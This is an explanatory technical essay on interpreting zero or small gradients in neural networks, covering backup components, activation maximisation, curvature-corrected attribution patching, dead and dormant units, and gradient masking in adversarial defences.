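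Edin and colleagues compare redundancy to Judea Pearl's example of a firing squad. Two soldiers shoot a prisoner, and either shot would have been fatal. Stopping one soldier wouldn't have saved the prisoner, so neither counts as responsible under a test that stops them one at a time. McGrath and colleagues similarly ask whether the responsible component is the one that produces the answer in the intact model or the backup that takes over after an ablation. They suggest using actual causality, a framework Joseph Halpern developed, in which something can count as a cause if it would have made a difference under suitable changes to the other causes.

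Whether a component counts as important depends on what the researcher wants to know. If they want to know what happens when only that component is removed, a total effect of zero is the correct answer and the component is unimportant. An explanation of how the intact model produces its output should include a name mover even if a backup would replace it completely, but not the inactive backup. Someone who wants to remove an ability from the model needs to find both the name mover and the backup.

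Rushing and Nanda think the problem is manageable for circuit research, where researchers mostly need to decide whether a component belongs in the circuit, not how large its effect is. A few components usually have much larger effects than the rest, so they stand out even after losing most of their measured effect. For example, an effect of 10 still measures 3 after 70% compensation. But this argument fails when the compensation is complete, and it is weaker for components near the cutoff for inclusion.

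Measuring only the direct effect would avoid compensation, and is easy to do for every component. But as Kramár and colleagues point out, the direct effect is zero for any component that works only by supplying information to later ones, including every component at a token before the last. A component with zero direct effect may therefore still be essential, and one with zero total effect may be doing work that a backup would do if it were removed.

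## Telling a maximum from a plateau

If a large change to an input or activation alters the output, a zero gradient at the current value has two possible explanations. The function may have levelled off, as in part A of the six-input function, or it may be at a peak, as in part B, where even a small change lowers the output. Researchers often look for peaks to find out what a unit responds to most, so they need to know whether they have reached one.

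### Searching for the strongest input

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, introduced a search called activation maximisation. It keeps the trained weights fixed and looks for the image that solves

x* = argmax h(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

where h is the unit's response and ‖x‖ is the length of the image when treated as a list of pixel values. The search starts from random pixels. At each step it computes the gradient of h with respect to the pixels, moves the image a little in that direction, and rescales it to the length ρ, which is the average length of the images in the dataset. It stops when the response hardly rises any more.

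The length must be fixed because many units otherwise have no maximum. A first-layer unit computes w·x plus a bias before applying its fixed function, and this sum grows without bound as x grows along w. With the length fixed at ρ, the best image is ρw/‖w‖, a scaled copy of the weights.

At that image, the gradient of the sum is still w, which isn't zero. It points straight out of the sphere of images with length ρ, so following it would only make the image longer. The part of the gradient along the sphere is zero, as at any smooth maximum. One can check a peak found this way by subtracting the part of the gradient g that points along x and seeing whether the remainder, g − (g·x)x/ρ², is zero. The full gradient is zero only at peaks that exist without the length limit, such as part B's at b = 1.

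The search can also stop in places that aren't peaks. If the random starting image gives a ReLU unit a summed input of −3, the unit's output and gradient are both zero, and the search returns the starting image unchanged. A sigmoid unit, whose output is 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) for a summed input z, levels off at both ends, where its gradient is close to zero. Erhan and colleagues used sigmoid units and avoided this problem by maximising z instead of the output. The same change helps with a ReLU unit that outputs zero, but not if all the ReLUs in an earlier layer output zero too.

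### Restarts and natural examples

Restarting the search from other random images is a check that takes little compute. Erhan and colleagues ran nine searches per unit in networks with three hidden layers, trained on handwritten digits or on 12 × 12 patches of natural images. For third-layer units, most of the nine searches ended at roughly the same pattern, with similar responses. When they used 20 × 20 patches, the searches no longer converged on a single optimum.

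If searches restarted from different points end at the same pattern, they probably didn't stall, because a stalled search ends near where it started. But this agreement doesn't show that the unit responds only to that pattern. *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks* (2018) tested this on a model of a complex cell, a type of neuron in the visual cortex that responds to stripes of one orientation almost regardless of where the light and dark bars fall. The model responded slightly more strongly to one position, and four of six searches ended there. Adding a term that rewarded differences between the six images spread them evenly over all the positions.

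Two searches that end at different images may have found separate peaks or two points on the same ridge. *On the Level Sets and Invariance of Neural Tuning Landscapes* (2022) used recordings from an experiment by Wang and Ponce to map the responses of neurons in the visual cortex, and also studied units in a network trained to recognise objects. In the network's middle layers, the peaks were much steeper in some directions than in others, and "mountain ridges" connected them. Measuring the response to images between the two endpoints, rescaled to the same length, would help to distinguish separate peaks from a shared ridge.

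Another check is to compare the result with the dataset images that excite the unit most, rescaled to the same length. If a real image gets a stronger response, the search has stalled or found a minor peak. But a much stronger response to the artificial image isn't necessarily a good sign. Berkes and Wiskott (2006), in *On the Analysis and Interpretation of Inhomogeneous Quadratic Forms as Receptive Fields*, warn that the optimum may be an atypical input that pushes the unit far outside its normal range, while quite different inputs account for most of its activity. Real images are also hard to interpret, because it's hard to see what the top ones have in common or which part of each one matters.

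### Curvature at the peak

Neither check shows which changes the unit tolerates. Berkes and Wiskott read this from the second derivatives. They studied units of the form

g(x) = ½xᵀHx + fᵀx + c

where H is the Hessian, f is a list of weights and c is a constant. They had trained 50 such units on small patches from moving natural images, and the units behaved much like complex cells.

Let x⁺ be the best input of length r, and w a direction of length 1 along the sphere. The second derivative of the response in that direction is

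wᵀHw − (∇g·x⁺)/r²

The first term is the curvature of g, and the second comes from the bending of the sphere and is the same in every direction. At a maximum, the total can't be positive. If it is strongly negative in some direction, the response falls quickly and the unit is selective for that aspect of the input. If it is near zero, the response changes little, at least nearby. Comparing the totals therefore ranks directions by how well the unit tolerates changes along them.

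For one unit, the best input was a patch of stripes. The change that reduced the response least was shifting the stripes sideways. After a 90° move around the sphere in this direction, which produces an image perpendicular to the original, the response was still 99.6% of its maximum. Moving in another direction rotated the stripes, and the response fell below 80% of its maximum after a 55° move around the sphere.

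The eigenvalues of H, which are its curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions called eigenvectors, roughly explain both results. If we ignore the linear and constant terms, the response after a move of angle α from the first eigenvector towards the i-th is

cos²α + (μᵢ/μ₁) sin²α

as a fraction of the maximum, where μ₁ is the largest eigenvalue. The unit's top three eigenvalues are 6.56, 6.54 and 4.72. The second gives 99.7% at 90°, and the third gives 81% at 55°, close to the result for rotation.

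Berkes and Wiskott judged whether a second derivative was unusually near zero by comparing it with 50,000 second derivatives from random quadratic functions that had the same mean and variance on their images as the trained units. By this standard, 28% of the directions they tested in the trained units were unusually tolerant, and 46 of the 50 units had at least three such directions.

This comparison is needed because units have some tolerance at almost every input. At an ordinary point, where the gradient along the sphere isn't zero, the slope is zero in every direction perpendicular to the gradient, and the response stays exactly constant over a whole surface of inputs. Finding that a small rotation of an arbitrary image doesn't change a unit's response therefore means little, because countless other changes to that image don't change it either.

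Curvature also reveals saddle points, where the response has a maximum in some directions and a minimum in others. In a unit with no linear term, each eigenvector scaled to length r is a critical point on the sphere. For the striped-patch unit without its linear term, the second derivative at the third eigenvector, in the direction of the first, would be 6.56 − 4.72 = +1.84. If a search stopped there, moving toward the first eigenvector would still raise the response.

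This analysis is exact for quadratic units only near the optimum, and for other units the quadratic form is an approximation. For deeper networks, Erhan's *Understanding Deep Architectures and the Effect of Unsupervised Pre-training* describes tools for visualising an upper-layer unit's "invariance manifold", the surface of inputs over which the unit's response changes little.

### Why ReLU networks need finite steps

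In a network made only of weighted sums and ReLUs, the second derivatives are zero almost everywhere, because the network is a linear function of its input as long as no ReLU switches on or off. Where a ReLU switches, the gradient jumps and the second derivative doesn't exist. Automatic differentiation therefore returns zero curvature both on a plateau and beside a sharp peak.

Measuring curvature along the sphere doesn't solve this problem. When H is zero, only the second term of the curvature formula remains, and it is the same in every direction, so a ReLU unit would appear equally selective for every possible change.

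The remedy is to measure curvature over a finite step h:

C(h) = [f(x + h) − 2f(x) + f(x − h)]/h²

The table compares part A at a = 2 and part B at b = 1 with the tent-shaped function 1 − |t − 1| at t = 1. A network can build this function from two ReLUs.

| Function | Second derivative from software | C(2) | C(1) | C(0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part A, a plateau | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Part B, a smooth peak | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
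| Tent, a sharp peak | 0 | −1 | −2 | −20 |

As the step h shrinks, the curvature estimate C(h) goes to zero on the plateau, settles at the true curvature for the smooth peak, and grows without limit for the sharp one. The step can't be too small, because dividing by h² magnifies rounding errors. For outputs near 1 in 32-bit numbers, a step of 0.001 can produce an error of about 0.1 in C(h). Gradient ascent with a fixed step size can jump back and forth across the sharp peak, because the slope is +1 just before it and −1 just after it.

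An image with thousands of pixels has too many directions to test this way. *Stretch-and-Squeeze*, a method from *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025), searches for informative directions without gradients. It starts from an image that excites the unit strongly, then looks for images that preserve the unit's response but differ as much as possible from the first image at an earlier stage of the network. The method can reveal large changes that the unit tolerates and that measuring local curvature would miss. It also works on biological neurons, which have no gradients to compute.

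### Adding curvature to attribution patching

Language models have smooth components, such as softmax and normalisation, so curvature is more useful there. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, use it to correct attribution patching. Let M be the metric as a function of one component's activation a, and let δ be the change that patching makes to it. Then

M(a + δ) − M(a) = ∇M·δ + ½δᵀHδ + remainder

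The first term is the usual attribution patching estimate, and the second corrects for curvature. If the Hessian changes smoothly along the way, the remainder is at most proportional to the cube of the length of δ.

H has an entry for every pair of numbers in the activation, but the correction needs only the product Hδ, which software can compute without building H:

1. Run the model and compute the gradient g = ∇M in one backward pass, keeping a record of the operations so that g can itself be differentiated.
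2. Take the dot product g·δ, a single number, with δ held constant.
3. Run a second backward pass to get the gradient of that number with respect to a. This is Hδ.
4. Take the dot product of Hδ with δ and halve it.

In part B, moving b from 1 to 0 makes δ = −1. The gradient g is −2(b − 1), which is 0 at b = 1, so attribution patching predicts no effect. The second-order correction takes the derivative of g·δ = 2(b − 1), which is 2, then multiplies it by δ and halves it. The result is −1, which equals the true effect because B has no terms beyond the quadratic. In part A, δ is −2, but the gradient is 0 at a = 2 and stays 0 nearby, so the correction is also 0, even though the true effect is again −1.

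Adding curvature helps almost as little when a softmax is saturated. When the attention score in the earlier example falls from 8 to −2, the attention weight changes by −0.88. The gradient alone predicts a change of −0.003, and adding curvature brings the prediction only to −0.02.

For large changes like this one, Zhang and Wang divide δ into K equal steps and recompute the gradient and curvature at the start of each. In their error bound, the remainder shrinks in proportion to 1/K². Five steps give −0.95 for the attention weight and −0.8 for part A. The improvement for part A comes entirely from the new gradients. Each step needs two backward passes, so five steps take ten. Integrated gradients with ten passes, using evenly spaced midpoints, gives −0.88 for the attention weight, so curvature isn't the best use of the computation in this example.

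### A score for unreliable estimates

To find the components that need correcting, Zhang and Wang divide the size of the correction by the size of the original estimate:

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2|∇M·δ|)

An R of 0.1 means that curvature would change the estimate by 10%, and an R above 1 means that it could reverse the estimate's sign. For the saturated attention weight, R is 5, because the slope and curvature of a nearly saturated softmax have almost the same size, which makes R about half the change in the attention score. R therefore flags this case, even though the curvature correction recovers only about 2% of the true effect.

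On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the components whose estimates were off by more than 50%. Only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large, which is acceptable for a first filter.

However, the score fails when the original estimate is exactly zero, because it divides by that estimate. Zhang and Wang then set R to infinity, so the procedure always flags the component. In the six-input function, this flags every input, including d, which the network doesn't use. The unscaled correction, ½δᵀHδ, is more informative here because it is −1 for b and 0 for all the others. It therefore identifies the smooth peak but can't distinguish between saturation, redundancy, disuse and cancellation. Zhang and Wang recommend falling back on a bound for the total error, but the bound assumes that the metric has second derivatives all along the path. Part A has no second derivative at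 a = 1, where its slope jumps.

As with path methods, correcting a single component takes more computation than patching it exactly, so the correction saves computation only if one product Hδ covers many components. Zhang and Wang compute the correction for all components together. On Pythia-410M this took 2.2 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.8 for attribution patching.

Each component's share of a joint product also includes its interactions with the others. For example, if the metric is M = xy and x and y both go from 0 to 1, changing either one alone has no effect, yet the joint product gives each a correction of 0.5. This correction could be a useful hint that the two components interact, but it's wrong as an estimate of the effect of patching either one alone.

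### Where the curvature comes from

Zhang and Wang argue that most of the error in attribution patching comes from the rest of the network responding to the patch, and little from the patched component itself. They compared the curvature of the whole metric with that of a neuron's own activation function. Across three model families, the metric's curvature was 2 to 66 times larger, and the two had a correlation of only 0.04. Correcting the estimates with the activation function's curvature alone produced errors above 750%.

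This comparison is weaker than it looks. If a neuron turns its summed input z into an output y = f(z), the chain rule gives

d²M/dz² = (d²M/dy²) × f′(z)² + (dM/dy) × f″(z)

The last term is the neuron's own contribution, but Zhang and Wang compare the total with f″(z) alone, leaving out the factor dM/dy. That factor varies between neurons and can be negative, so the correlation could be near zero even if all the curvature came from the neurons' own functions.

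Their other measurements suggest that, for neurons, much of the error comes from the activation function. In Pythia-410M, attribution patching had a median error of 35.2% when they patched neurons before the activation function and 4.3% when they patched them after it. Correcting for curvature reduced the error by 67% in the first case and 7% in the second. This supports Kramár and colleagues' choice to patch neurons after the function. Attention head outputs have no activation function immediately after them, so their error comes from later in the network.

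### Results on models with up to 9 billion parameters

The main test measures the average error of the estimates for the five components with the largest true patching effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. Most components were attention heads. The table shows six of the fourteen combinations of model and task. "Names" is the Mary and John task, and "facts" is the task of completing factual sentences.

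| Model and task | Attribution patching | Curvature, one step | Curvature, five steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | not run |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% | not run |
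| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% | not run |

The correction worked very well on the names task in GPT-2 and Llama. In Pythia-410M, a single step doubled the error because the patch moved the activation too far for a quadratic approximation to be accurate. Using five steps fixed this. Zhang and Wang didn't run integrated gradients on the largest models because running them separately for each head would have taken about 25 GPU-days per task.

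The results on the facts task are harder to explain. Integrated gradients along one head's own path should give the exact patching effect with enough steps, but on Gemma-2-2B the error of both methods leveled off at about 41%. More steps didn't help on Pythia's names task either, where integrated gradients had an error of 17.3% with 10 steps and 18.5% with 35. The methods probably share some other source of error, such as a mismatch between the effect they estimate and the one used to measure their error. The lack of improvement from extra steps also weakens the claim that the five-step correction beats integrated gradients with less than a third of the compute, since that comparison uses the 35-step result.

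Head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 is a more useful example for someone who has found a suspiciously small gradient. This head detects repeated words, and on the names task it had the seventh-largest true effect of the model's 144 heads, at 0.765. Attribution patching estimated its effect at 0.174 and ranked it 27th, low enough to leave it out of a 20-head circuit. Its reliability score was 1.32, well above the threshold. Correcting for curvature raised the estimate to 0.404, which is about half the true effect but was enough to move the head up to 12th.

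## Whether the network learned to ignore something

The tests described so far examine a zero on one input or one pair of prompts. A zero that recurs across thousands of inputs may mean that the network learned to ignore the part in question. It could also occur because none of those inputs required that part, or because the part was already inactive before training. In some cases the architecture forces the zero whatever the weights are.

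### Dead, rare, dormant and saturated units

The simplest case is a hidden unit that seems to do nothing. Researchers use several terms for such units, with different meanings.

| Name | Definition | Effect of removing the unit |
|---|---|---|
| Dead | outputs zero on every input tested | none on those inputs |
| Rare | outputs zero on almost all inputs | possibly large on the few where it fires |
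| Dormant | average output is tiny compared with the rest of its layer | usually small on average |
| Saturated | output stays near a limit of the activation function, which may be far from zero | possibly large if the replacement is zero, small if it is the unit's average |

*Maxwell's Demon at Work* (Dufort-Labbé, D'Oro and colleagues, 2024) uses a stricter definition of death. It calls a unit inactive if it outputs zero on the entire training set, and dead only if it becomes inactive during training and stays that way. For activation functions that seldom output exactly zero, a unit counts as inactive if its output stays within a small threshold of zero, such as 0.01.

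*The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) defines a unit as dormant if its average absolute output, divided by the average for its layer, is below a chosen threshold. A unit that rarely fires can easily meet this definition. For example, a unit that outputs 5 on one input in 10,000 and 0 on the rest has an average of 0.0005. If the layer's average is 0.1, the ratio is only 0.005, but the unit may still decide the answer on the one input where it fires.

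A silent ReLU has a zero gradient at its summed input and incoming weights, because its slope there is zero. The gradient with respect to its output is generally not zero, since it measures how the loss would change if the unit began to fire. Searching for zero gradients at the outputs will therefore miss most dead units. Recording the activations is easier and more reliable.

If a unit fires on none of N independent inputs, one can be 95% confident that it fires on fewer than about 3/N of inputs from the same distribution. A unit that fired at that rate would have only about a 5% chance (e⁻³) of not firing on any of the N inputs.

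### Silent neurons in OPT

Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, counted dead neurons in OPT, a family of ReLU language models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. They ran more than 20 million tokens of encyclopaedia articles, code, legal texts, mathematics and other material through the models, and recorded which neurons ever produced a non-zero output. In some layers of the largest model, over 70% of neurons output zero every time. The layers with many dead neurons were all in the first half of the network, and larger models had more dead neurons.

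Voita and colleagues point out that these neurons may be unable to fire, or may respond to patterns so rare that none occurred in the data. With 20 million independent tokens, the 3/N rule would give an upper limit on a silent neuron's firing rate of about one token in 7 million. Tokens from the same document aren't independent, so the real upper limit is higher.

The neurons that did fire make the second explanation quite plausible. Many of them detect single words. The 66-billion-parameter model has 5,351 neurons that fire on one to five tokens, usually variants of one word such as "weather" and "Weather", and on almost nothing else. A detector for a word that didn't occur in the 20 million tokens would have looked dead. The layers with the most dead neurons were also those where the remaining neurons fired least often. Voita and colleagues also found neurons that fire only at the first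 few positions of a text, which would have looked dead in a test that skipped the start of each document.

A silent unit's weights can sometimes show whether it detects anything. *Stochastic activations* (2025) trained ReLU models with an architecture similar to Llama 3 and found a large fraction of units whose incoming weights had a norm below a thousandth of the average. It calls these units dead neurons. No ordinary input can make such a unit respond strongly, so its weights are much better evidence that it detects nothing than its silence on a sample of text. Weight decay is a likely cause of the tiny weights, because it keeps shrinking the weights of a unit that no longer receives a gradient. A silent unit with normal-sized weights could still detect something rare.

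### Removing silent units during training

In *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers*, Wild and Anderson (2024) tested whether inactive hidden units become useful later in training. Their language model had six layers with 32,768 hidden units each. At step 50,000 of a million, they identified the units that stayed at zero for every token in a batch of 8,192 and forced them to remain at zero for the rest of training. This removed about 30% of all hidden units, but accuracy from then on did not differ statistically from that of a normal run. When they removed the same fraction at random, performance collapsed.

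The random-removal control shows that the network couldn't spare just any 30% of its units. The mask probably caught some rarely active units as well as dead ones, because a unit that fires on one token in 10,000 has a 44% chance of staying silent for 8,192 tokens. But average accuracy is a poor test of whether those rare units matter. If a unit matters on one token in 100,000, losing it changes the average by at most 0.001 percentage points.

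In a second experiment, Wild and Anderson trained a new network whose layers had only as many units as the original network had ended up using. The new network still left similar proportions unused. In the first layer, the original used 7,455 of 32,768 units, or 23%, and the new one used 1,364 of 7,455, or 18%. The new network also performed substantially worse, so the units that fell silent in the original were useful at the start of training, perhaps because a larger pool of random units is more likely to include good ones.

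### Whether a unit's death is learned

A unit may become inactive because the network does not need it, or by accident. Dufort-Labbé and colleagues attribute most cases to noise in training. Each update uses a small random batch of examples, so the weights fluctuate. These fluctuations can push an active unit below its threshold, where its gradient is zero. Its weights then stop fluctuating, so it tends to stay inactive unless changes in earlier layers alter its inputs. In tests on small networks trained on 10,000 handwritten digits, using only the noisy part of the gradient made units inactive about as often as normal training did. Gaussian noise, which also changes the weights of inactive units, left far fewer inactive.

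Wild and Anderson doubt that accidents explain what they saw. Very few of their units turned off during the first 8,000 steps, when the learning rate was at its highest, and a great many turned off soon afterwards. They think this fits a network that is settling on a set of features. But their runs with other learning rates give the noise explanation some support, since the network kept 77% of its units in use at a peak rate of 0.001 and only 70% at 0.003. (At 0.005 it was again 70%.)

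Both processes may well operate in the same network, so a dead unit is weak evidence that the network had learned to do without whatever the unit responded to. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues, 2026) reports preliminary results suggesting that measures against dead neurons improve performance in very sparse language models, which would be surprising if only unneeded units had died.

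### Smooth activation functions and gated units

Few current language models use plain ReLUs. GELU and SiLU are smooth replacements that resemble ReLU for large inputs but don't output exactly zero for negative ones. SiLU is z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z is the summed input. A ReLU unit that is switched off has zero output and zero slope, but a SiLU unit's output and slope are zero at different values of z.

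| Summed input z | ReLU output | ReLU slope | SiLU output | SiLU slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0 | 0 | −0.0005 | −0.0004 |
| −1.28 | 0 | 0 | −0.28 | 0.00 |
| 0 | 0 | undefined | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.76 | 1.09 |

SiLU has its minimum at an input of about −1.28, where the slope is zero but the output is about −0.28, so the unit still contributes. At an input of zero, the output is zero but changes readily with the input. When the input is far below zero, the output is almost zero, but the gradient isn't exactly zero, so training can in principle still make the unit active again.

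Most recent models also use gated units, which according to *Prox* (2026) have largely replaced plain ReLU and GELU layers. A gated unit computes two weighted sums, u and g, and outputs u × SiLU(g). The output's slope with respect to each sum has the other sum as a factor. If u is 0 and g is 3, the output is 0. Its slope with respect to u is 2.86, while its slope with respect to g is 0 only because u is currently 0.

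Because exact zeros are so rare in these models, Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues measured the highest proportion of activations they could set to zero while preserving 99% of the model's accuracy (*Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, 2025). For each token, they kept the largest activations and zeroed the rest. In the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, the proportion they could zero tended to rise with model size.

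The share of activations that could be zeroed also varied a lot between tasks. In the feed-forward layers of LLaDA-8B, which generates text by gradually filling in masked words, the share was 83% on a test of physical common sense but only 51% on a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. The set of zeroed units also changes from token to token. High sparsity of this kind means that most units matter little for any one token, but every unit could still matter for some token.

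Cetin and colleagues trained gated models with up to 2 billion parameters, using ReLU at the gate so that exact zeros would occur. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model with 5,632 units per layer, an average of 911 were active on a given token. A mild penalty on activity during training lowered this to under 30, while average accuracy on seven tasks only fell from 46.4% to 46.2%. But the tokens that activated the most units often activated more than ten times the average number. Informative words, such as "Vermont" and "formaldehyde", activated more units than fragments of web addresses did. In a sample without such words, many useful units would look dispensable.

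### Controls for a learned insensitivity

The same difficulty arises with inputs as with units. In images of handwritten digits, for example, the corner pixels are always black, with a value of 0. The loss gradient for a weight on a corner pixel is the gradient at the unit it feeds into times the pixel's value, so it is always 0. Training leaves that weight at its random starting value, or shrinks it slightly through weight decay. The trained network may therefore respond to a corner pixel that isn't black in a new image. A network can learn to ignore an input only if that input varies during training without being useful.

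Four comparisons help to establish whether training produced an insensitivity:

| Comparison | If the network learned it | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| The same network with random weights | the zero disappears | the zero remains, so the architecture produces it |
| Earlier checkpoints | the zero appears during training | the zero is there from the first step |
| Inputs outside the range of the data | often still no response | a response, so the data never reached a threshold |
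| Large changes chosen without gradients | still no response | a response, so the local gradient was misleading |

Some gradients are zero whatever the weights are. A language model that predicts the next token has no access to later tokens, so the gradient of a prediction with respect to them is zero both before and after training. When randomising the weights for comparison, shuffling the trained weights within each layer as well as drawing new ones helps, because trained weights are often larger than initial ones and size alone affects how many units saturate. Comparing against several random versions is better than using just one.

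Wild and Anderson compare the trained network with an earlier checkpoint. In the first layer, 97% of the units were active in the first batch of training and only 13% at the end, so training clearly caused the drop. In the last layer, the share of active units rose from 88% to 96%. In each layer, between 0.3% and 7% of the units were silent both in the first batch and at the end, so learning need not explain their silence.

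The third comparison is harder to interpret. Part D of the six-input function responds to an input of 8, for example, but this doesn't show that D matters on the data, which never come near its threshold. An unusual input can also activate almost any part of a network.

In its work on splitting a network's weights into separate components, Apollo Research counts components as inactive only if the output stays the same when they are turned down by any amounts and in any order, including all the way off, while the active components stay on. By this criterion, c₁ and c₂ in the six-input function are not both inactive, because C falls when both are switched off. The two paths in E are not both inactive either, because turning down one before the other changes the output. D meets the criterion. Checking every route is impossible in a large model, but sampling random partial combinations approximates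 this check.

### Saliency maps from random networks

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) applied the random-weights comparison to methods that explain image classifiers with saliency maps, which colour each pixel by its importance to the prediction. They replaced the trained weights of an Inception network with random values, one layer after another from the output down, redrawing the maps after each one.

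After the upper layers had become random, the network no longer recognised anything, and maps made from plain gradients changed, as they should. Maps from guided backpropagation changed very little. This method alters the backward pass at each ReLU so that only positive signals get through, and its maps trace the edges in the image. They look convincing to people because the edges belong to the objects. A dark region in such a map is therefore weak evidence of what the network has learned to ignore.

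Methods that multiply a gradient by the input give every black pixel a value of zero, even when the network's weights are random. The resulting map can therefore still show the outline of a digit.

A method that passes the randomisation test may still be wrong about which pixels matter. Plain gradients pass, although they fail on every saturated unit. The test is still useful to someone who has found a zero, because it compares the scores before and after the weights are randomised. If the same pixels have near-zero scores afterwards, those scores aren't evidence that the network learned to ignore them.

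### Small gradients mistaken for robustness

Research on adversarial examples shows most clearly that a small gradient doesn't always mean a network has learned to ignore something. Adversarial examples are inputs changed slightly to make a classifier give the wrong answer. The usual attack follows the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. If that gradient is tiny, the attack fails, and the classifier appears to have learned to ignore small changes.

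*Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) proposed defensive distillation, which seemed to teach networks to ignore adversarial perturbations. The method divides the logits by a temperature, such as 100, before the softmax during training, but not when the trained network is used. The success rate of attacks on a digit classifier fell from about 95% to under 0.5%.

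With two classes and a temperature of 100, a probability of 0.99 requires a logit gap of about 460, since 460/100 = 4.6. Without dividing by the temperature, the wrong class has a probability of about e⁻⁴⁶⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰, which 32-bit numbers store as zero. The loss gradient vanishes because the softmax is saturated, but the logit gap may respond to the input as much as before. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) attacked the logits instead of the probabilities and succeeded every time.

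Researchers call this gradient masking. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine learning conference and found that seven relied on gradients that were missing, misleading or random. Its attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. Some defences used operations with no useful derivative, like the rounding discussed earlier, and others made the gradient vanish through very deep computations.

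Several of their warning signs also apply to other zero gradients. It is suspicious if random changes find a failure that gradient-based search at the same distance missed, or if attacks that don't use the gradient do better than ones that do. An attack that is allowed to make very large changes should always succeed, because it can turn the image into a different one, so a gradient-based attack that still fails is broken.

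A search without gradients can also fail if it tries random changes. With thousands of pixels, a random change is nearly perpendicular to any particular direction, so it can easily miss the one that matters. Changes taken from a similar network, or from a real image of another class, are more informative than random noise.

### Insensitivity that was real

Sometimes a network does ignore a large and meaningful change. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, built image classifiers whose computation can be run backwards. Together, the logits and the many other numbers in the final layer determine the input exactly, but only the logits affect the classification.

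"Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability" combined the logits from one image with the network's remaining outputs from another, then ran the invertible network backwards to get a new image. To a person, the new image looked like the second one, but the classifier gave it exactly the same logits as the first. This worked for handwritten digits and for ImageNet photographs.

Any classifier must map many images to the same logits, since an image has far more numbers than there are classes. Surprisingly, the ignored part contained nearly everything a person would use to name the object. Jacobsen and colleagues trace this to the training loss. Once some features are enough to classify the training images, the loss does little to make the network use any others, even if they are just as predictive.

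In this case, the controls are consistent with the zero gradient. Even a large change to the input, found without using gradients, doesn't change the output. Defensive distillation failed the same test. But a network may also learn to ignore something it shouldn't, such as the shape of an object.

### Whether well-learned behaviour has small gradients

Small gradients may instead be a sign of learning, because functions that a network performs reliably tend to saturate, as the softmax does when a classifier is nearly certain. If hidden components saturate in the same way, gradient methods will miss what the network has learned best.

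A commenter raised this objection in the discussion of Apollo Research's method, whose first version used gradients to decide which weight components were active. The commenter thought it "backwards" to leave out what a network has learned to do reliably, since this is probably some of its most important structure, and gave a saturated softmax as the clearest case.

The researchers replied that they had tried switching off components one at a time and noticed little difference, though mostly on a model they had coded by hand. They agreed that plain gradients would probably not be enough in larger models. Another participant had found gradient and ablation scores almost identical in practice, especially with integrated gradients. The objector conceded that it was unclear how often the problem arises in current language models.

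General agreement between the scores doesn't answer the objection, which is about a minority of components. A plot of thousands of scores can show nearly perfect agreement even if ten important components have scores of zero. The AtP* work described earlier found such a minority, mostly among queries and keys. Single-component ablation may also miss redundant parts, so even perfect agreement wouldn't rule out parts that both methods missed.

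Another reply is that a saturated softmax can't convey much information. If an attention head always puts nearly all its weight on one of two tokens, its choice carries at most one bit. If it chooses the same token 99.9% of the time, the choice carries about 0.01 bits on average. If it can choose among 1,000 tokens, the limit is about 10 bits.

This is correct as a statement about information, but a single bit can decide whether the answer is Spain or China. The limit also applies only to the choice of token. The value that the head copies from the chosen token can contain far more information, and it passes through a weight near 1, so its gradient is intact. Saturation in attention therefore hides how the head selects a token much more than what it copies, which narrows the objection considerably.

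The best recent evidence that gradient-based methods can find well-learned structure comes from *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The paper looked for the neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that make verbs agree with their subjects, which language models do very reliably. Of the model's more than 450,000 neurons, about 200 were enough to reproduce its preference for the right verb almost perfectly when all the others were set to their average values. Setting just those 200 to their averages removed nearly all of the preference. If the method had overlooked important neurons, the 200 it found should not have been enough to reproduce the preference.

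However, the method, RelP, doesn't use ordinary gradients. During the backward pass, it treats the attention weights, the normalisation factors and part of the SiLU as constants. At a summed input of −1.28, where the slope of SiLU is zero, RelP uses the ratio of output to input, 0.22. It needs one backward pass and found better circuits than integrated gradients did with ten. Its success is partly evidence for the objection, because replacing local slopes improved the results.

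The experiment also couldn't detect two of the things the objector had in mind. The first is what makes a head attend where it does, because RelP holds the attention weights fixed and the attention layers ran as usual in the tests of neuron circuits. The second is a neuron that does the same thing on every sentence. Replacing such a neuron with its average has no effect, so it would look unimportant however much the model depended on it. Replacing it with zero, or with its value on quite different text, might reveal it.

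In a second case, Arora and colleagues examined how the model answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They selected 23 neurons by hand from 257 with high scores from a gradient method, sorted them into six groups, and multiplied the activations in each group by a constant. This changed the model's top answer for every group except the one they had labelled "state", even though its neurons had high scores. So a high gradient score also needs checking with an intervention.

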